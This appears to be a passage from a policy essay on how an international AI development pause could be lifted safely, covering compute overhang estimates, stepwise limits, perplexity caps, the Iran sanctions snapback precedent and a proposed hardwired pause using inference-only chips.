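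Governments can raise their chance of stopping in time by keeping their inspectors and chip registers after the pause ends. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. That capacity is an option in Arrow and Fisher's sense, worth having even if the government never uses it. If a government dismissed its inspectors as soon as it lifted a pause, it would lose most of that option to save a little money.

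### When delay also does lasting harm

Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting because damming a valley is irreversible, while a decision to leave it alone can be changed later. Waiting is not fully reversible in the case of an AI pause, since the people who die during it will not come back. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* concedes that AI might also have helped humanity avoid other existential risks.

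These harms can be added to the same calculation. If advanced AI would have prevented all of the 0.1 percent yearly risk that Carlsmith sees from other catastrophes, a year's delay adds an expected loss of 1. This doubles the expected loss from waiting and raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 percent. A secret programme could matter more. If each year of waiting brought a 1 percent chance that a careless country would build superintelligence first, and half of such attempts ended in catastrophe, the expected loss from waiting would rise from 1 to 6 and the threshold from 0.25 to 1.5 percent.

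So irreversible harm from delay weakens the case for waiting without removing it. How much it weakens the case depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than a year's delay. Someone who thought a catastrophe would be only 100 times as bad would lift the pause at 2.5 percent, even if nobody could reverse the decision.

The objection also has a political version. Waiting normally leaves governments free to lift the pause later, but if Matthew Barnett is right that a long pause could become an indefinite ban, waiting gradually takes that choice away. PauseAI wants to state clearly when development should resume, and suggests the point at which people can build "provably safe AI". This may help less than PauseAI hopes, because developers might never meet that condition.

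### How large the overhang could be

An overhang could make lifting a pause harder to reverse, because it would leave people less time to notice a problem. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, it would grow 1,024-fold (2¹⁰) during a five-year pause. Research capacity, which grows with the square root of computing power, would be 32 times as great.

In Gan's model, developers working at full speed need 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they paused for five years at the start of that period and governments then removed every limit at once, they would have 32 times the research capacity, and by the same equations the whole advance would take about one month.

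The growth rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Assumption | Computing power after five years | Research capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 1,024 times | 32 times |
| Doubles every year | 32 times | 5.7 times |
| Doubles every 2.5 years | 4 times | 2 times |

The last row uses Nora Belrose's estimate, quoted by PauseAI, that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would be 16 times as great after ten years. Belrose's figure leaves out growth in spending, while Gan's covers all the chips that a developer installs. Growth during a pause would probably fall between the two, because companies forbidden to train new models would have less reason to buy chips but would still need some to serve their customers.

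PauseAI thinks there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely. A reader commenting on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, argued that many technologies would show no overhang because research into them is the bottleneck. The reader added that AI may differ because computing power will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

An overhang would not leave the world with more powerful AI than it would have had without a pause, since the chips would have existed anyway. Five years of safety research should also help. In Gan's model, a year of research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of its previous level, so five equally productive years would cut it to about 0.6 percent. The model also assumes that a given gain in capability is as dangerous to make in a day as in a year. This seems to understate the danger of a sudden jump, because in only a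 month inspectors can run few tests and governments barely have time to meet.

### Raising the limits in steps

The most obvious remedy is to raise the limits gradually. Suppose the parties quadruple the computing power allowed for a single training run at each step, then study the new models for three months before deciding on the next. Raising the limit 1,024-fold would take five steps, or 15 months. If a test went badly, the parties would have to reverse a fourfold increase instead of a thousandfold one.

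Better algorithms complicate this. If they improve threefold each year, a developer could match the old frontier after five years with 1/243 of the computation. After a complete halt to frontier training, the first permitted run should therefore be much smaller than the last run before the pause. If the parties began at the old size, they would apply five years of better methods all at once, before formally raising any limit. Restrictions on research would reduce the resulting jump in capability, but nobody would know by how much until someone trained a model.

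A limit based on results would account for better methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a more capable model usually has a lower score. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

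One worry is that developers could game perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For example, they could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z", and its score on ordinary text would presumably understate its abilities. Pachocki himself noted that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and doesn't capture advances made after pre-training. It would still be useful as one of several checks before each step, because a developer would have to game the other checks as well.

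Another remedy is to pause hardware too. PauseAI supports halting relevant improvements in chips, which would stop part of the overhang from forming. It would also like to halt improvements in algorithms, but expects this to be harder to enforce.

Governments could also agree on what would make them stop again. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out such a scheme for developers. Each time a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. They resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. If governments adopted such triggers before lifting a pause, they would not have to negotiate during an emergency. But they would have to respond quickly. In Gan's model, the second half of the 18-month advance takes only about three months, even without an overhang.

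### The return of sanctions on Iran

The best-known legal device for restoring a lifted restriction comes from the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and other countries lifted sanctions. The deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a nuclear weapon, and *AI breakout time* (2026) suggests designing an enforceable AI pause with similar controls. The governments that distrusted Iran also wanted to ensure that Russia and China could not veto the return of United Nations sanctions.

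The Security Council endorsed the deal in July 2015, in Resolution 2231, and ended its earlier sanctions in January 2016 after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. The resolution allowed for their return, or snapback, as follows:

1. A country that takes part in the deal notifies the Council that Iran is seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
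3. If it doesn't, the old sanctions come back automatically.

A permanent member could veto the resolution in the second step and so restore the sanctions even if the other fourteen members objected. This power was due to expire on October 18, 2025.

The first attempt to restore UN sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal failed. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the nuclear limits the following year. In August 2020 the United States notified the Security Council of Iran's violations, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members disagreed. A month later the American government declared that the sanctions were back, but almost everyone ignored the declaration, and the next administration withdrew the claim.

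Iran went on to enrich uranium to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors lost access to the most important ones. On August 28, Britain, France and Germany notified the Council. They offered to delay the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the governments did not reach a deal.

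On September 19, four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Nine votes were required, so the resolution failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the sanctions returned that weekend.

Iran, Russia and China called this legally void. They argued that the European governments had broken the deal themselves and had not properly followed its dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had begun that procedure in January 2020, in response to Iran's violations. On October 18 Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired, so some of the world's largest economies treated the sanctions as law and others did not.

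Snapback worked as a voting rule because it restored the sanctions on Iran without the consent of two permanent members of the Security Council, Russia and China. But it could not make them enforce the sanctions, or undo what Iran had learned about building centrifuges while the sanctions were lifted. An AI pause would be harder to enforce, because the United States and China would have to restrict their own AI development, whereas Russia and China only had to stop trading certain goods with Iran.

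The American attempt in 2020 is a good reason to write down who may use such a power, and whether a country loses it by leaving or breaking the agreement. Britain, France and Germany waited more than six years after Iran's first violations, and acted only seven weeks before their power expired. One reason was that the power restored all the old sanctions together, which would probably destroy what was left of the deal. A power to reverse only the latest step of a lifting would be easier to use early. It would also need to be quicker than the Iran deal's, which took 30 days, after a dispute procedure that could add about five weeks. Thirty days is a third of the time the last half of the advance takes in Gan's model.

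### One party to tighten, all to loosen

Under the Iran rule, one country could tighten the restriction, but loosening it again would take a new Council decision that any permanent member could veto. The MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, applies a similar rule to individual training runs. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so either could block it. The draft requires consensus for decisions that cover the whole treaty, such as extending an emergency cut in the limits beyond thirty days.

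The earlier example of two parties shows the difference. Each party independently has a 0.9 probability of judging that development may continue if it is safe, and a 0.2 probability if it is unsafe. Both had to agree to lift the pause, and a year later they vote on whether to restore it.

| What happens at the next vote | Either party can restore the pause | Both must agree to restore it |
|---|---|---|
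| Development is safe, but the pause returns | 19% | 1% |
| Development is unsafe, but it continues | 4% | 36% |

If a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as a year's delay, and restoring the pause would prevent it, the first rule is better as long as the chance of danger is above about 0.06 percent. That rule also makes the original decision easier, because a hesitant government knows it can change its mind without asking anyone.

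A government could restore the pause whenever a rival pulled ahead. Even with honest voting, a justified decision to lift the pause would have only about a 35 percent chance of lasting five years. Companies that expected another halt might rush to finish their largest training runs first.

A compromise would let any party restore the previous limit for perhaps 90 days, after which it would lapse unless a second party agreed to keep it. If the agreement had only two parties, they could refer the question to a technical panel. During the 90 days, companies would keep the newest models on their own computers and publish no weights, so that governments could still withdraw those models if the concern proved justified. Drafters would have to limit how often a party could do this, since otherwise one government could keep extending the limit by raising a new concern every 90 days.

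### The hardwired pause

Factories take longer to change than legal rules, which can change in a day. In October 2026 the Berkeley statistician William Fithian, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than twenty colleagues proposed a "hardwired" pause that would use this difference. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run approved models but are not practical for training new ones. Holliday told Nautilus that the result would be a "temporary but durable" stop to training, for maybe ten years.

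The plan depends on few companies being able to make advanced chips. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen explain in Mint that one Dutch company, ASML, supplies all of the most advanced machines for printing them, and that shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. As inference-only chips became plentiful, governments would phase out the older chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. They could still keep some training-capable chips in internationally supervised "scientific preserves", for research that everyone could see.

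Krueger (2026), a co-author of the plan, says in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips working for four to six months. If there were 20 million chips and 0.1 percent escaped control, a cheat who somehow collected all 20,000 would need roughly two years to do the same run. Better algorithms would shorten that time, which is why Fithian and his co-authors say the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

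Inference-only chips are not ready yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of manufacturing them as medium and estimates that it would take one to four years. People could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, so designers would have to make future ones particularly bad at it. Until then, governments would have to rely on inspectors. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simple rule for a temporary pause that would require companies to use all their computing power for inference. A government could impose such a rule on existing chips and lift it just as quickly.

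A hardwired pause would greatly reduce the overhang, because the world would end it with fewer chips that could train frontier models, rather than a thousand times as many. It would also force a gradual restart. If factories made 10,000 training-capable chips each month after the pause was lifted, they would need ten months to make as many as were used to train Astra. A government that changed its mind in the second month could stop the factories before anyone had trained anything remarkable.

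The delay that a hardwired pause adds to a restart is useful if officials lift the pause too early, but does more harm than good if they wait long enough. In the option-value example, each year of delay causes a loss of 1 and gives researchers a 40 percent chance of finding a flaw. If officials lift the pause when the chance of danger is still 5 percent, a restart that takes a year prevents an average loss of 20. If they wait until the chance is 0.1 percent, as they should if the decision is irreversible, a restart that takes three years causes a loss of 3 and prevents an average loss of only about 0.8.

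A pause could also create new supporters for keeping it in place after it should have ended. One type of inference-only chip has an approved model built permanently into its circuits. Such chips are not very attractive now, because companies often replace their models, but a long pause would make them a better investment. Lifting the pause would then make them obsolete, so their owners would have good reason to object. Fithian and his co-authors also warn that developers of frontier models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented it.

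Holliday writes of a temporary pause, while Krueger calls for an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium". The same chips would suit either, so the exit clause would have to specify whether the pause was temporary or indefinite. Otherwise, a country that agreed to a ten-year pause might no longer have the means to resume development when it ended.

Restarting after a hardwired pause would still be much faster than rebuilding the whole industry, because the factories would have kept running and engineers would have kept their skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

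Inspectors would need to keep their skills too. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) argues against relying mostly on checks that chips are only running approved models. Checking that a training run stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue, and lifting a pause in steps requires such checks. If inspectors had spent ten years learning only how to confirm that nobody was training, governments might have to choose between keeping the whole pause and lifting it with little supervision. The scientific preserves would be a good place to practise checking training runs.

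Governments could shorten the restart by keeping a larger stock of training-capable chips in the preserves, or a production line ready to make more. But a government that seized the preserve on its territory could use the same chips for a breakout. The stock should therefore be large enough to train the models permitted at the first step of lifting the pause, but too small to train models much beyond those.
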